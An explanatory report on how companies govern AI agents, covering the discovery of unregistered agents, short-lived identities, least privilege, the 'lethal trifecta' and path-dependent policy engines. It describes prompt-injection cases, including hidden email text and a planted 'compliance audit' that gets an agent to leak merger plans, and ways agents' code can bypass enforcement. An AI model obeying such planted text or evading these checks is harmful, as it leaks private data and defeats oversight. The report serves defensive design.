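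- Companies discover agents instead of registering them, because anyone who can call a model through an API, a connection for software, can create one. This defeats the official inventory. Controls that depend on it cover only the agents that someone reported, which are probably not the most worrying ones.

Neither paper shows how often these failures happen. Kaptein and colleagues offer a conceptual framework without experimental results. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which is testing its own control system for agents in a few private pilots, and they report no measured outcomes from the pilots.

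### A difference in kind or in degree?

Both papers conclude that agents need a different kind of governance. Kaptein and colleagues write that the difference is "not merely one of scale", and Oswal and Cadeddu that the mismatch is "not a matter of degree". Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Older controls judge either a design before the system runs or one step at a time while it runs.
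2. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent will do.
3. Some of the harm that companies want to prevent depends on a sequence of steps.
4. A control that ignores earlier steps can't detect that kind of harm.

If all four are true, agents need a control that evaluates each proposed action together with the earlier steps, before the action takes effect.

Some older controls do consider earlier actions, so the claim about them is too sweeping. Card companies have long flagged purchases because of earlier ones, and banks restrict what employees may work on after they have seen confidential information about a deal. Kaptein and colleagues say only that access control hardly ever takes earlier actions into account. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) bases its scheme on how institutions have traditionally controlled consequential acts. The agent plans as it likes but must present the required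 evidence before it does anything irreversible, much as a finance department might refuse to pay without an approved order. This avoids having to judge the agent's reasoning, but the relevant evidence for an outgoing email may include what the agent has read, so the control may still have to consider earlier steps.

How well a company can predict an agent's actions depends on how it builds the agent. According to IMDA, most agents in companies combine fixed rules with some autonomy. Even when a company can't predict the exact sequence of actions, it can often list the worst things an agent with a small set of tools could do. It can't do this for an agent that runs arbitrary code on a machine connected to the internet.

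Some harm depends on a sequence of steps, but much of it comes from a single step. Checking each step can catch a payment to the wrong supplier or the deletion of a database. A company can also prevent some dangerous sequences by dividing permissions, so that the agent that reads confidential files can't send external email. But then no single agent can complete a legitimate task that requires both permissions.

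The last premise follows from the information available to such a control. Suppose an agent sends a consultant the same kind of email twice, once after reading a public price list and once after reading merger plans. A rule based only on the sender and the type of action must treat both emails alike. A content filter might recognise an identity number or a phrase from the merger plans, but it could easily miss advice based on those plans.

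Some rules therefore need information that most existing controls don't use, but that doesn't mean companies should replace those controls. Kaptein and colleagues accept this and say that the objective of governance is not new and that every organisation with agents should keep prompts, access control, guardrails and content filters. Oswal and Cadeddu likewise say that each older mechanism is right for the users or services it was designed for.

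IMDA sees more continuity, describing the risks of agents as familiar because an agent is still software built on a language model. It inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software as well as the model's tendency to invent facts, show bias, leak data and follow planted instructions. These problems appear differently in an agent, however. Where a chat model would state a false fact, an agent may call a tool that doesn't exist, or invent a stock figure that leads later steps to order too much. IMDA leaves open whether systems of several agents create new kinds of risk, since researchers are still studying this.

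*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises companies to handle AI within their established security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks, so proven methods such as access management and incident response still apply. A separate AI team could also miss an attack that starts in a conventional system and later reaches an agent. But the agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents, and they recommend a central policy check on each action, which is close to what Kaptein and colleagues want.

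The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen a middle course and plans to adapt its existing catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, separately for different uses of AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists generative AI, single agents and multi-agent systems among these uses. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because a presidential order changed the government's terminology. The work is at an early stage, and in October 2026 the project's page offered an outline only for predictive AI.

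Much of this dispute comes from comparing different things. IMDA classifies what can go wrong, and a data leak belongs in the same category whether or not an agent causes it. Kaptein and colleagues ask what information a check needs to prevent the leak. For rules that depend on earlier steps, governing an agent differs in kind from governing a chat model, because a check on single steps cannot enforce them, however strict it is. For most other rules, the difference is one of degree. A company can reasonably leave agents with its existing security team and add checks on sequences of steps where an agent's permissions are dangerous in combination.

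### Cases near the boundary

A chat assistant that reads an employee's mailbox is an agent if the model decides what to search for, reads the results and searches again, although its action space is small. If the software always runs one search and gives the results to the model, it is a chat assistant with retrieval. Instructions planted in an email can make either one give a false summary, and the employee still reads the output before anything happens.

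This changes once the assistant has write access. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* reports that NIST's concept paper treats a workplace copilot that creates calendar entries as an example of an agent system. Even a calendar invitation can send text to people outside the company. Permissions also tend to be broader than the task requires. ASD's ACSC gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The company should therefore reclassify the assistant when its permissions change, even if its chat window looks the same.

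A fixed workflow with one model step is not an agent, even if it acts without a person. Suppose software asks a model to label each invoice "pay", "hold" or "query", and then does what the label says. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes an agent from a workflow by the agent's loop, and this software calls the model only once per invoice. Its designers know every possible route, so they can test the model's labels against past invoices and limit payments. But the company can't govern the workflow like a chat model either, because nobody reads the answer before the software uses it, so a planted instruction that changes "hold" to "pay" would cost the company money.

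Oswal and Cadeddu concede that their architecture would be excessive for some systems. They consider simple guardrails inside the application sufficient if it has a small, fixed set of actions, stays within one trusted environment, and no one will ever need to prove its conduct to an outsider. The invoice workflow meets the first condition, but may not meet the others if suppliers dispute its decisions. Some products that companies call agents are also close to this case. IMDA's framework describes a system at Bank of Singapore that extracts information from clients' financial documents and drafts a memo on the source of their wealth. Its agents do narrow tasks when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people make the decisions.

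A coding agent in a sealed environment, or sandbox, has the opposite profile. It may write programs, run them and build its own tools for hours without asking anyone, but nothing it does can affect another system. The company can therefore focus on what enters and leaves the sandbox instead of judging every step. It should keep passwords and customer data out, and review the code before using it elsewhere. This review is similar to checking a chat model's answer before using it, but it takes expertise that the person who requested the code may lack.

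This reasoning depends on the environment being sealed, and outside text can get in if the agent can download software packages. Kaptein and colleagues point out that checking actions before they happen assumes the agent stays within the environment where the checks operate, and nobody has proved that an agent able to run code always will. Singapore's Government Technology Agency began cautiously, giving coding agents to its own staff for lower-risk systems, without connections to external tool servers. It later let users choose sandboxes in which agents could run some commands without constantly asking for approval.

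Delegation best supports the view that governing an agent differs in kind from governing a chat model. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a financial institution that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals away from its traders. An advisory agent reads data about a deal and then gives a task to a trading agent. The reply may contain related information, which the advisory agent then holds alongside the restricted data. Neither agent has broken a rule that applies to it alone, so a control must take into account what both have done.

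Delegation can also let an attacker use someone else's authority. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to finance, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust it. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The log looks legitimate because the purchasing agent did perform the actions. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, reduces such risks by restricting agents built into suppliers' products to the suppliers' own systems by default.

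### IMDA's four dimensions as a working scheme

IMDA's framework organises its advice into four dimensions, which cover an agent from the decision to build it to its daily use. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework in January, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Its case studies mostly describe what companies set up and give little evidence of how many failures this prevented. The framework is still a useful scheme because, unlike Microsoft's four layers, it covers who is responsible as well as what the software enforces. The manufacturer's invoice agent, which investigates unpaid invoices and can request payments, shows how the framework works.

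IMDA's first dimension is to assess and bound the risks upfront. The manufacturer should ask whether it needs an agent at all, since a fixed workflow might handle most mismatched invoices. If it does, it considers how much money a mistake could cost, whether the bank could recover a payment, and whether outsiders can send text to the agent, as they can by emailing an invoice. It then limits the agent to paying accounts already on file and gives it no tool for changing a supplier's bank details. IMDA prefers such limits to an instruction in the prompt, because an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls, IMDA also recommends several agents with narrow roles over one with unrestricted access.

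Next, the company has to make humans meaningfully accountable. PwC Singapore divided responsibility for an agent system that drafts reports among four groups. The owner of the use case is responsible for whether the use is appropriate, a technology risk team advises on controls, the developers build and monitor the system, and the users check each draft before relying on it. The manufacturer already requires a manager's approval for large payments, and could make its head of accounts the owner of the use case. It also needs to agree with its suppliers on who must report a fault or a change in the model.

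Technical controls and processes apply throughout the agent's life. Before launch, the manufacturer tests complete tasks, including whether the agent requests approval when it should and calls the right tool with the right inputs. It repeats the tests because the agent may act differently each time. IMDA's framework describes a test of an internal agent system at City Developments, a Singapore property company. Testers logged into accounts with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about other parts of the business, such as a hotel's revenue, to see whether the system would reveal the answers. The manufacturer might first launch its agent in one department, then monitor what it does and review any change to its model or tools.

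The remaining dimension is enabling end-user responsibility. The accounts clerk should know what the agent can do, what data it uses, which mistakes are common and whom to contact when it makes one. IMDA warns that people can lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level work, so the clerk also needs enough practice to be able to match invoices by hand. If nobody in the department can do the job any more, the company can't easily switch the agent off.

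IMDA intends companies to revisit these decisions. If monitoring shows the agent repeatedly trying to pay for parts that never arrived, the manufacturer should correct the payments and also reconsider whether the agent needs the payment tool.

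## Finding, identifying and limiting agents

Limits on an agent's permissions work only if the company knows that the agent exists and can recognise its requests. Suppose an analyst in the manufacturer's purchasing department spends an afternoon building an agent that compares open orders with the emails in the department's mailbox every hour and writes to any supplier that has missed a delivery date. The agent runs on one of the company's cloud servers and uses the analyst's own login, and nobody in IT knows about it.

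Oswal and Cadeddu divide the job of governing such an agent into five parts, which they call primitives:

- Discovery: does this agent exist, and does the company know about it?
- Identity: what is it, provably?
- Governance: may it do this? The answer has to come before the action takes effect.
- Attestation: what happened, in a form that an outsider can check? A signed log can provide this.
- Supply chain: what is the agent made of, and has that changed?

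They argue that none of the five can replace another. An identity check can recognise an agent that identifies itself, and a policy can determine whether to allow an agent that requests permission, but an agent that does neither escapes both. They don't claim the list is complete.

### Finding agents nobody registered

The analyst's agent won't appear in any official register. Oswal and Cadeddu instead propose comparing evidence from code that builds agents, running software, and credentials (the keys, passwords or certificates that give a program access). They consider it fairly easy to find candidates. Reconciling the lists is harder, and the discrepancies between them are the useful result.

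| In the company's code | Running | Has its own credential | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | An experiment that nobody launched |
| No | Yes | Yes | Software with access to company systems that nobody has reviewed |
| Yes | Yes | No | An agent using an employee's login |
| No | No | Yes | A retired agent whose key still works, or one running where the scan can't see it |

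Oswal and Cadeddu treat code that has not been launched as harmless and a running program with an unexplained credential as a much larger problem. The other two rows extend their reasoning. In the manufacturer's case, the scan finds a server calling a language model with a company key that does not appear in any code in the company's records. The security team asks who set up the server and soon finds the analyst.

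The comparison would have failed if the analyst had run the agent on a laptop with a personal AI subscription, because all three lists would have been blank and so would not have disagreed. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, warns that agents on employees' own machines make it hard to keep a central record. Network traffic to AI providers might reveal some of these agents. Agents built into a supplier's product are also easy to miss, because they run on the supplier's computers.

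Nobody has shown how many unregistered agents this method finds. Oswal and Cadeddu have written and tested a scanner for code, but their system doesn't run it yet. They also admit that another component, meant to verify records, verified none for fifty days while its status read "ready". A scan that reports no unregistered agents could be broken in the same way. The manufacturer can check by occasionally launching a harmless unregistered agent and seeing whether the scan finds it.

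Once a company has found its agents, IMDA recommends issuing all their identities and permissions from one central system and removing those no longer in use. This is meant to prevent agent sprawl, in which agents multiply without anyone managing them. Central registration also makes it less critical to find every agent. If the orders system rejects any program without an identity from the central system, an unregistered agent can't get in unless it uses an employee's login.

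### Why an agent needs its own identity

The delivery agent uses the analyst's login, so the logs can't show which of them sent a supplier an insulting email. The analyst may be blamed for an email the agent sent, or may avoid blame for their own by saying the agent sent it. NIST points out that this matters most where a company must be able to prove who did something, as with financial transactions and health records.

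The agent can also access everything else available through the login. The analyst may be able to open their own payslips, a shared folder of contracts and the staff directory, none of which relates to late deliveries. Stopping the agent is also awkward, because suspending the login locks the analyst out.

IMDA advises giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and linking that identity to a person, department or supervising agent accountable for the agent. The company should also record the capacity in which the agent is acting. For example, a delivery agent acts for its department when it runs on its hourly schedule, but for the purchasing director when the director asks it about an order. The two capacities may require different permissions.

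IMDA's rule of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This is simple to apply with one user and one agent, but current systems handle shared agents badly. If the director and a trainee both use the delivery agent, it needs to apply different limits to each. An agent that creates further agents to do parts of its work causes a similar problem, because login systems are typically built for a single individual.

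### Credentials that last for minutes

A separate identity doesn't help much if anyone can copy it. Developers often give agents an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. The key typically works for anyone who has it until someone cancels it. NIST says people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an intruder or another agent can find them.

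A safer method ties the credential to the running program, or workload. Oswal and Cadeddu use SPIFFE, an open standard for this, and their version works roughly as follows:

1. The delivery agent starts on a server. A small helper program beside it, called a sidecar, asks the company's identity service for a credential.
2. The identity service checks facts that the agent can't choose for itself, such as what the program is, where it is running and under which system account.
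3. If these match an entry for the delivery agent, the service issues a credential that expires within minutes. The sidecar keeps renewing it while the agent runs.
4. The agent connects to the orders system using mutual TLS, a form of encrypted connection in which both sides prove who they are.
5. To withdraw access, the identity service stops issuing new credentials.

Someone has to create the entry when the company first deploys the agent, but copies started later don't need individual approval, which suits agents that exist for a single task. A stolen credential is much less useful because it expires within minutes, whereas a forgotten API key could work for years. To stop an agent faster, Oswal and Cadeddu's system has a kill switch that takes effect at the agent's next request.

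The orders system must take the agent's identity from the connection. If it relied on a name written in the request, an agent could claim to be any other agent, perhaps because it was following a planted instruction.

Even a perfect credential proves only which program is calling. If an attacker replaces one of the agent's software components, the agent may still identify itself correctly and request only permitted actions. The agent's behaviour can also change without new code, because the model chooses tools partly by their descriptions, which someone can edit. This is why Oswal and Cadeddu include the supply chain among their five primitives, although their control system doesn't check it before allowing an action.

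### Standards for agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds worked examples of security practice with commercial products, is considering a project on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out the idea in February, with comments open until April. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a conference talk. The project would focus on agents that companies run themselves. For now, it excludes external agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*.

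The work is still at an early stage. In mid-November, the web page for NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project ("SI" stands for "super intelligence") had a summary of the comments and a collection of resources, but not yet the draft project description. NIST has made more progress on the underlying technology. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the temporary credentials that online services use.

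Companies mostly agree that agents should have unique identities, narrow permissions and very fast revocation. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found support for these measures from firms such as Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare in responses to NIST's request for views on securing agents. Okta sells identity software, so its support is unsurprising. The respondents also agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but don't cover everything agents need.

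There is less agreement on the technical details. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, identity consultant Flanagan (2026) tries to sort out the competing proposals. Two groups independently proposed ways of authorising agents, and both called theirs AAuth. One would extend OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's account without knowing the password, while the other takes a rather different approach. A third proposal comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

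A company doesn't need to wait for one standard to prevail. NIST considers OAuth and SPIFFE good enough to start with, and both can already provide short-lived, narrowly limited credentials. But building many agents around one supplier's version of a draft standard would be risky, because the draft may change or be dropped.

### Least privilege and least agency

Least privilege means giving a user or agent only the access its task needs. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, adds least agency, which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task needs. If a simpler program can do the job, the company shouldn't use an agent.

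To apply least privilege to the delivery agent, the manufacturer lets it read order numbers and delivery dates but not prices, open only the mailbox that suppliers write to, and send email only to suppliers on file. It can't delete anything. The agent still decides which suppliers to chase, how often and in what words. If it misreads a reply, it could stay within its permissions and still send the same supplier forty reminders over a weekend.

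Least agency reduces the decisions left to the model. Ordinary software can compare two dates, so it picks out the orders that are more than three days late. The model drafts one email for each of these orders and stops. The permissions are unchanged, but the forty reminders can't happen because the model no longer chooses when to write. Reducing agency alone wouldn't have been enough either, because an agent that follows a fixed procedure but can read every price may still put a price in an email.

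According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD adjusts its approval process to how much agency an agent has. It sorts agents into five levels by factors such as their permissions, the data they use and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review. Those at the highest need technical controls that check their actions as they run, and MSD is installing these controls before it allows that much autonomy. The levels combine privilege and agency, which is convenient for deciding how much scrutiny a project needs, but a company still has to consider the two separately to decide what to change.

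Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to conventional software because nobody knows in advance all the access an agent will need. IMDA says agents may need permissions that change with the task and its risk, while most current systems grant fixed ones. If the limits are too tight, the agent fails at legitimate work and its owner asks for broader access, which may stay in place long after the task ends. Permissions that expire with the task or session avoid some of this.

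Restricting the agent's permissions may not be enough. NIST warns that even a strictly limited agent may exploit a software flaw, or find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. So the manufacturer also needs to remove old passwords and keys from anywhere the agent can read.

### From permission to pay to permission for this payment

Suppose the delivery agent does well and the purchasing department wants it to pay for express shipping when it needs a part urgently. The simplest method is to let the agent connect to the payments system. Engineers call this permission for a route, and gateways usually check only this. But the manufacturer wants the agent to pay only two approved couriers, up to £200 per order, and only when the order is already late.

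The courier, the sum and the order number are the request's parameters, and the model fills them in when it makes the tool call.

| The agent's request | Check on the route | Check on the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| £140 to an approved courier for a late order | Allows | Allows |
| £1,400 to the same courier | Allows | Refuses |
| £140 to an account number from an email | Allows | Refuses |
| £140 to an approved courier for an order that arrived yesterday | Allows | Refuses only if it looks up the order |

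The final request shows a limitation of checking parameters. The agent may wrongly state that the order is late, either because it misread an email or because someone planted a false date. A check that relies on this statement will approve the payment, so the check has to get the delivery status from the orders system. Even then, fifty payments could each be acceptable individually but not when taken together.

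NIST describes technical standards that are moving toward more specific permissions. OAuth permissions have traditionally been broad categories, such as access to payments. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request a narrower permission, which could include the payee and amount. A newer specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the details of a permission from one agent or service to the next, so that the permission narrows as they pass work along.

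Oswal and Cadeddu argue that no supplier can list every action in advance, because each customer gives its agents different tools. Their system refuses any action the customer hasn't defined and adds the action's name to a list for a person to review. If the delivery agent tries to book a courier before anyone has written a rule for it, the booking fails and "book courier" appears on the list. The system keeps one entry per type of action, because otherwise an agent that retries a refused request hundreds of times could fill the log. Each entry includes the names of the parameters but not their values, because nobody has yet decided whether the values are safe to store.

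Checking parameters also reduces privacy. To check whether an email is acceptable, the software may have to receive the recipient, the subject and perhaps the whole text. Refusing undefined actions doesn't limit how much data the software receives about permitted ones, so the manufacturer has to decide that separately, especially if another company runs the software.

### Three permissions that are dangerous together

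Even if an agent has only the permissions it needs, their combination can be dangerous. For example, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has all three of access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside world.

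An attacker could email the purchasing mailbox and use a line of tiny white text to tell AI systems to include other suppliers' recent messages in their reply. The delivery agent reads the email as part of its job, and its model wrongly treats the line as an instruction. The agent then collects the messages and sends them to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, and the agent uses only tools it has permission to use.

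The test is useful partly because a company can apply it to a list of permissions before the agent runs, without estimating how often the model follows planted instructions. But the three conditions are easy to overlook. A mailbox meets two of them by itself, since it contains confidential messages and anyone can send mail to it. Opening a web page also counts as communication with the outside world, because an agent can put stolen data in the address it requests.

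The manufacturer has already restricted the agent's emails to suppliers on file. This stops a stranger from receiving the stolen messages, but a dishonest supplier, or someone who had broken into a supplier's email account, could still get them. A stronger fix is to let the agent choose only an order number, which ordinary software then inserts into a standard reminder. The agent can still contact suppliers and has almost no way to include anything confidential, but it can no longer answer their questions.

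Using one agent to read the mailbox and another to write to suppliers helps only if the company also restricts what the agents can send each other. If the first agent can send the second a free-text summary, that summary may contain both an instruction planted in an email and private data from the mailbox.

Many useful agents fail the test, including most assistants that read and answer email, and failing it doesn't mean that a theft is likely. An agent that passes can still be unsafe. For example, one that reads emails from strangers and can make payments could lose the company money without having access to any secrets.

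### Keeping private data away from the agent

IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells privacy technology, removed private data from the agent that runs its monthly payroll. The salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of computer hardware that other software can't read. All calculations with sensitive data happen there. The agent gets only a reference code for each employee and, when the system flags a problem, a general reason.

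Before each payroll run, the human resources director issues a signed digital authorisation valid for that month. It specifies the agent's permitted routes, the employee records it may use, the government contribution rates, the limits on expense claims, and the maximum total transfer, which is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. The protected hardware checks every action against this authorisation, and blocks and records any that fall outside it.

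According to IMDA, this design eliminates the risk of sensitive data leaking from the agent. That is reasonable for the agent itself, because no planted instruction can make it reveal a salary it never received. The data could still leak from the protected hardware or the bank, and an incorrect expense claim could go through if it stayed within the limits. IMDA gives no results from attempts to break the system and no count of payroll errors.

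The method suits payroll because ordinary software can do the arithmetic, so the model doesn't need the figures. But the delivery agent has to read suppliers' emails, so the manufacturer can't replace their contents with reference codes.

### Expanding access in stages

A company can also begin with narrow permissions and expand them as it learns. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) did this with its coding assistants. At first, it limited them to its own staff and lower-risk systems and prohibited connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. It introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026.

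During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and tried a way for developers to connect to approved MCP servers. Testers then tested these protections by attacking them. The second phase, which was just starting when IMDA published the case in May 2026, would extend the assistants to developers in other government agencies and later to outside contractors. GovTech would also add approved connections gradually, starting with the design tool Figma.

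GovTech changed some controls because they were too inconvenient. Developers who wanted an MCP connection originally had to set up a complicated isolated environment on their own computers. Where it could, GovTech replaced this with the assistants' built-in sandboxes and a connection service managed by Cloudflare. NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy. The same is probably true of employees.

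A gradual release limits the harm from early mistakes, but a first phase with few incidents is weak evidence that the next will be safe. In the first phase, GovTech's own developers had training and worked on low-risk systems. Contractors working on other systems may make different mistakes. In its account, IMDA doesn't say how many incidents occurred in the first phase or what result would have led GovTech to stop.

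### What it costs to check every action

Oswal and Cadeddu are unusually open about the disadvantages of their design, one of which is delay. Before each action, the agent has to send a request over the network, then wait while the software applies the rules and saves a record. The paper gives no timings, but if each check took a twentieth of a second, the delivery agent would lose one second on a 20-step task, and a coding agent would lose more than four minutes on a 5,000-step task.

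They found that the sidecars were the biggest obstacle to adoption. Every agent needs one, along with shared storage, an entry in the identity service and a change to how the company deploys the agent. A governed agent takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one. Most of that code is reusable, so adding the tenth agent takes a small fraction of the work the first did. A company with only two or three agents may never reuse the code enough to justify the initial work.

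The system also refuses every action if the software that checks them stops working, so one fault can halt all of a company's agents at once. Oswal and Cadeddu accept this because the alternative is to let agents act unchecked when that software fails. An attacker could then cause a fault deliberately to get past the check. The harm from a halt depends on the agent. The delivery agent can send its reminders an hour late, but a payroll agent that stops on payday leaves people unpaid unless someone can run the payroll by hand. The checking software therefore has to be at least as reliable as the most important agent that depends on it.

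Oswal and Cadeddu's company sells the system, so they have little reason to exaggerate its drawbacks, and their account of these is probably more reliable than their case for its benefits. Their report describes the design but gives no measured outcomes, such as how many unknown agents the system found or how many harmful actions it stopped. The manufacturer would have to run a trial to find out whether the protection justifies the delays and refusals.

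## Rules that depend on what an agent has already done

Suppose the broadband company gives its repairs team an agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email. After a storm, the agent reads the records of 300 households that have lost their connection. It emails an outside contractor a list of the streets where residents depend on medical equipment, so that the contractor can start there. The agent is allowed to read the records and the contractor is an approved recipient, but the contractor has no right to the health information in the list.

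To stop this, the broadband company needs a rule such as "no external email after reading health data, unless a person has approved it". Such a rule depends on the agent's execution path, the ordered record of the steps it has taken on the task. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues proposed a general framework for writing and combining such rules.

### Scoring a proposed action

In this framework, software outside the agent, the policy engine, evaluates each action before it happens. Each rule is a policy with four inputs:

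- the agent, including its registered purpose and owner
- the path so far, including the input and output of every step
- the proposed action and its input (it has no output yet)
- a shared state with facts about all the company's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data

From these, policy *j* produces a violation score πⱼ between 0 and 1. The engine then combines the scores of all the policies:

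v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ)

If πⱼ is the probability that the action breaks rule *j*, then 1 − πⱼ is the probability that it doesn't. Multiplying these values across all the rules (∏) gives the probability that the action breaks none of them. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that it breaks at least one.

The company decides what happens at each level of v. The engine can allow the action, pause the task to ask for approval or give the agent a hint, or block the action and end the task. Most rules need only a short summary of the task, such as the number of steps so far and the most sensitive data the agent has read, so the engine doesn't need to reread thousands of steps each time it checks an action.

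Ordinary access control is a special case, a policy that returns 0 if the action's type is on the agent's list of permitted actions and 1 if it isn't. It ignores the path, the content of the action and the shared state. A company can therefore keep its existing permissions and add rules that depend on the path.

An instruction in the prompt doesn't fit the framework at all, because it only makes a forbidden email less likely. The same is true of telling the agent to consult the policy engine if the agent can skip the call.

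In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches. They asked an agent to summarise a document containing planted instructions that presented the theft of secret files as a compulsory compliance audit. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With rules enforced by FORGE, their policy engine, it leaked nothing in five trials and still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five trials with a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, can't show how often a newer model would obey the prompt, but the enforced rules didn't rely on the model obeying.

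### A worked example

Suppose the broadband company grades its data from 0 (public) to 4 (most sensitive), and health information is a 3. One policy scores any external email by the most sensitive data the agent has read during the task, divided by the top of the scale. Another limits a task to 100 steps and scores each action by the share already used. The agent has taken 20 steps when it proposes the email to the contractor:

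- data score: 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75
- step score: 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20
- v = 1 − (0.25 × 0.80) = 0.80

The company then adds a policy that a person must approve any external email before the agent sends it. This policy returns 1 until the path contains an approval and 0 afterwards. Before approval, v = 1 − (0.25 × 0.80 × 0) = 1. After approval, v goes back to 0.80.

| Proposed action | Data | Steps | Approval | v |
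|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one more record after 20 steps | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Email the contractor, not approved | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Email the contractor, approved | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Email public repair times after 80 steps, approved | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

Approval changes only one of the three scores, so the total stays above zero. If the company blocks everything above 0.75, the engine will still block the email after a manager approves it. The company therefore has to decide what an approval allows, as well as who can give it.

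The last two rows have the same total for different reasons. One email is risky because of what the agent has read, while the other is harmless but comes late in a long task. Anyone reviewing a paused action therefore needs to see the separate scores.

Some rules also depend on the order of the steps. Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule that a coding agent may publish its changes only after a security scan. Their policy requires scans that come after the latest edits and cover them. If it required only a scan somewhere in the path, the agent could scan its code, edit it again and publish the unscanned edits.

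### Information barriers between agents

Checking a single agent's path isn't always enough to keep news of pending deals from a bank's traders. Suppose a research agent asks an advisory agent about a company's outlook. The advisory agent consults a file on a planned takeover and replies with a cautiously optimistic paragraph. The research agent then proposes to send that paragraph to the trading desk.

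The research agent's own path contains only a question and an answer, and it has never opened the takeover file. But when the advisory agent read the file, the policy engine recorded a tag in the shared state for the advisers' side of the barrier, then copied the tag to the research agent along with the reply. The barrier policy returns 1 for any action that would take tagged information to the other side, so v equals 1 whatever the other policies return.

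The copying is the difficult part. Kaptein and colleagues say that barrier tags and the highest sensitivity level should pass back to the agent that delegated the task, but they consider the rest of the problem unsolved, including whether one agent's violation should count against the other.

Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, has built an engine of this kind, but its shared state can lag slightly behind events. If many agents act at once, the research agent's message could go out before the tag arrives. Making every agent wait for the latest state would prevent this but slow them all down. No engine can stop an adviser from getting around the barrier by reading the file and typing its contents into a chat with the research agent.

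Some evidence suggests that rules can hold across several agents. Palumbo and colleagues tested a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and side effects. Their rule required an agent to get a supervisor's approval in the current session before it consulted the US drug-label database. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without enforcement and none with it, because each blocked agent asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct either way, but enforcement raised the average trial time from 59 to 67 seconds.

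### How far to trust the scores

The framework's scores are untested and less precise than they look. A score of 0.75 for the contractor's email means that the data is three-quarters of the way up the company's scale, not that three in four such emails break a rule. Kyvvu treats its scores as measures of severity. To turn the framework's scores into probabilities, a company would need a large collection of past tasks in which people had marked the violations. Kaptein and colleagues call this the central open problem. They also propose that a company set a budget for the expected number of violations and get as much useful work as possible within it, but such a budget means little until the scores are probabilities.

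The formula also assumes that the rules fail independently, the same assumption that makes people overestimate stacked filters. Even if 0.75 and 0.20 were probabilities, the chance of breaking at least one of the two rules could be between 0.75 and 0.95, depending on how much they overlap. Adding rules can also raise v but never lower it. Ten policies that each return 0.1 combine to 0.65, which might block an action that none of them would have blocked alone. Kaptein and colleagues advise running new policies in a mode that only records their scores before letting them block anything.

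Both problems disappear if every policy returns either 0 or 1. Then v is 1 if the action breaks any rule and 0 if it doesn't, and nobody has to estimate a probability. Kaptein and colleagues expect most useful policies to work this way, so most companies can probably ignore the product formula and write yes-or-no rules about the path.

Those rules still need correct labels. If someone had graded the health information 1 instead of 3, the contractor's email would score 0.40 after approval. The engine must also observe every action, but an agent that can write code might put the reading and the sending into one script, which the engine would record as a single step. FORGE controls only the channels that its developers have connected to it, so code that opens its own network connection bypasses it. The company also needs a sandbox for such agents.

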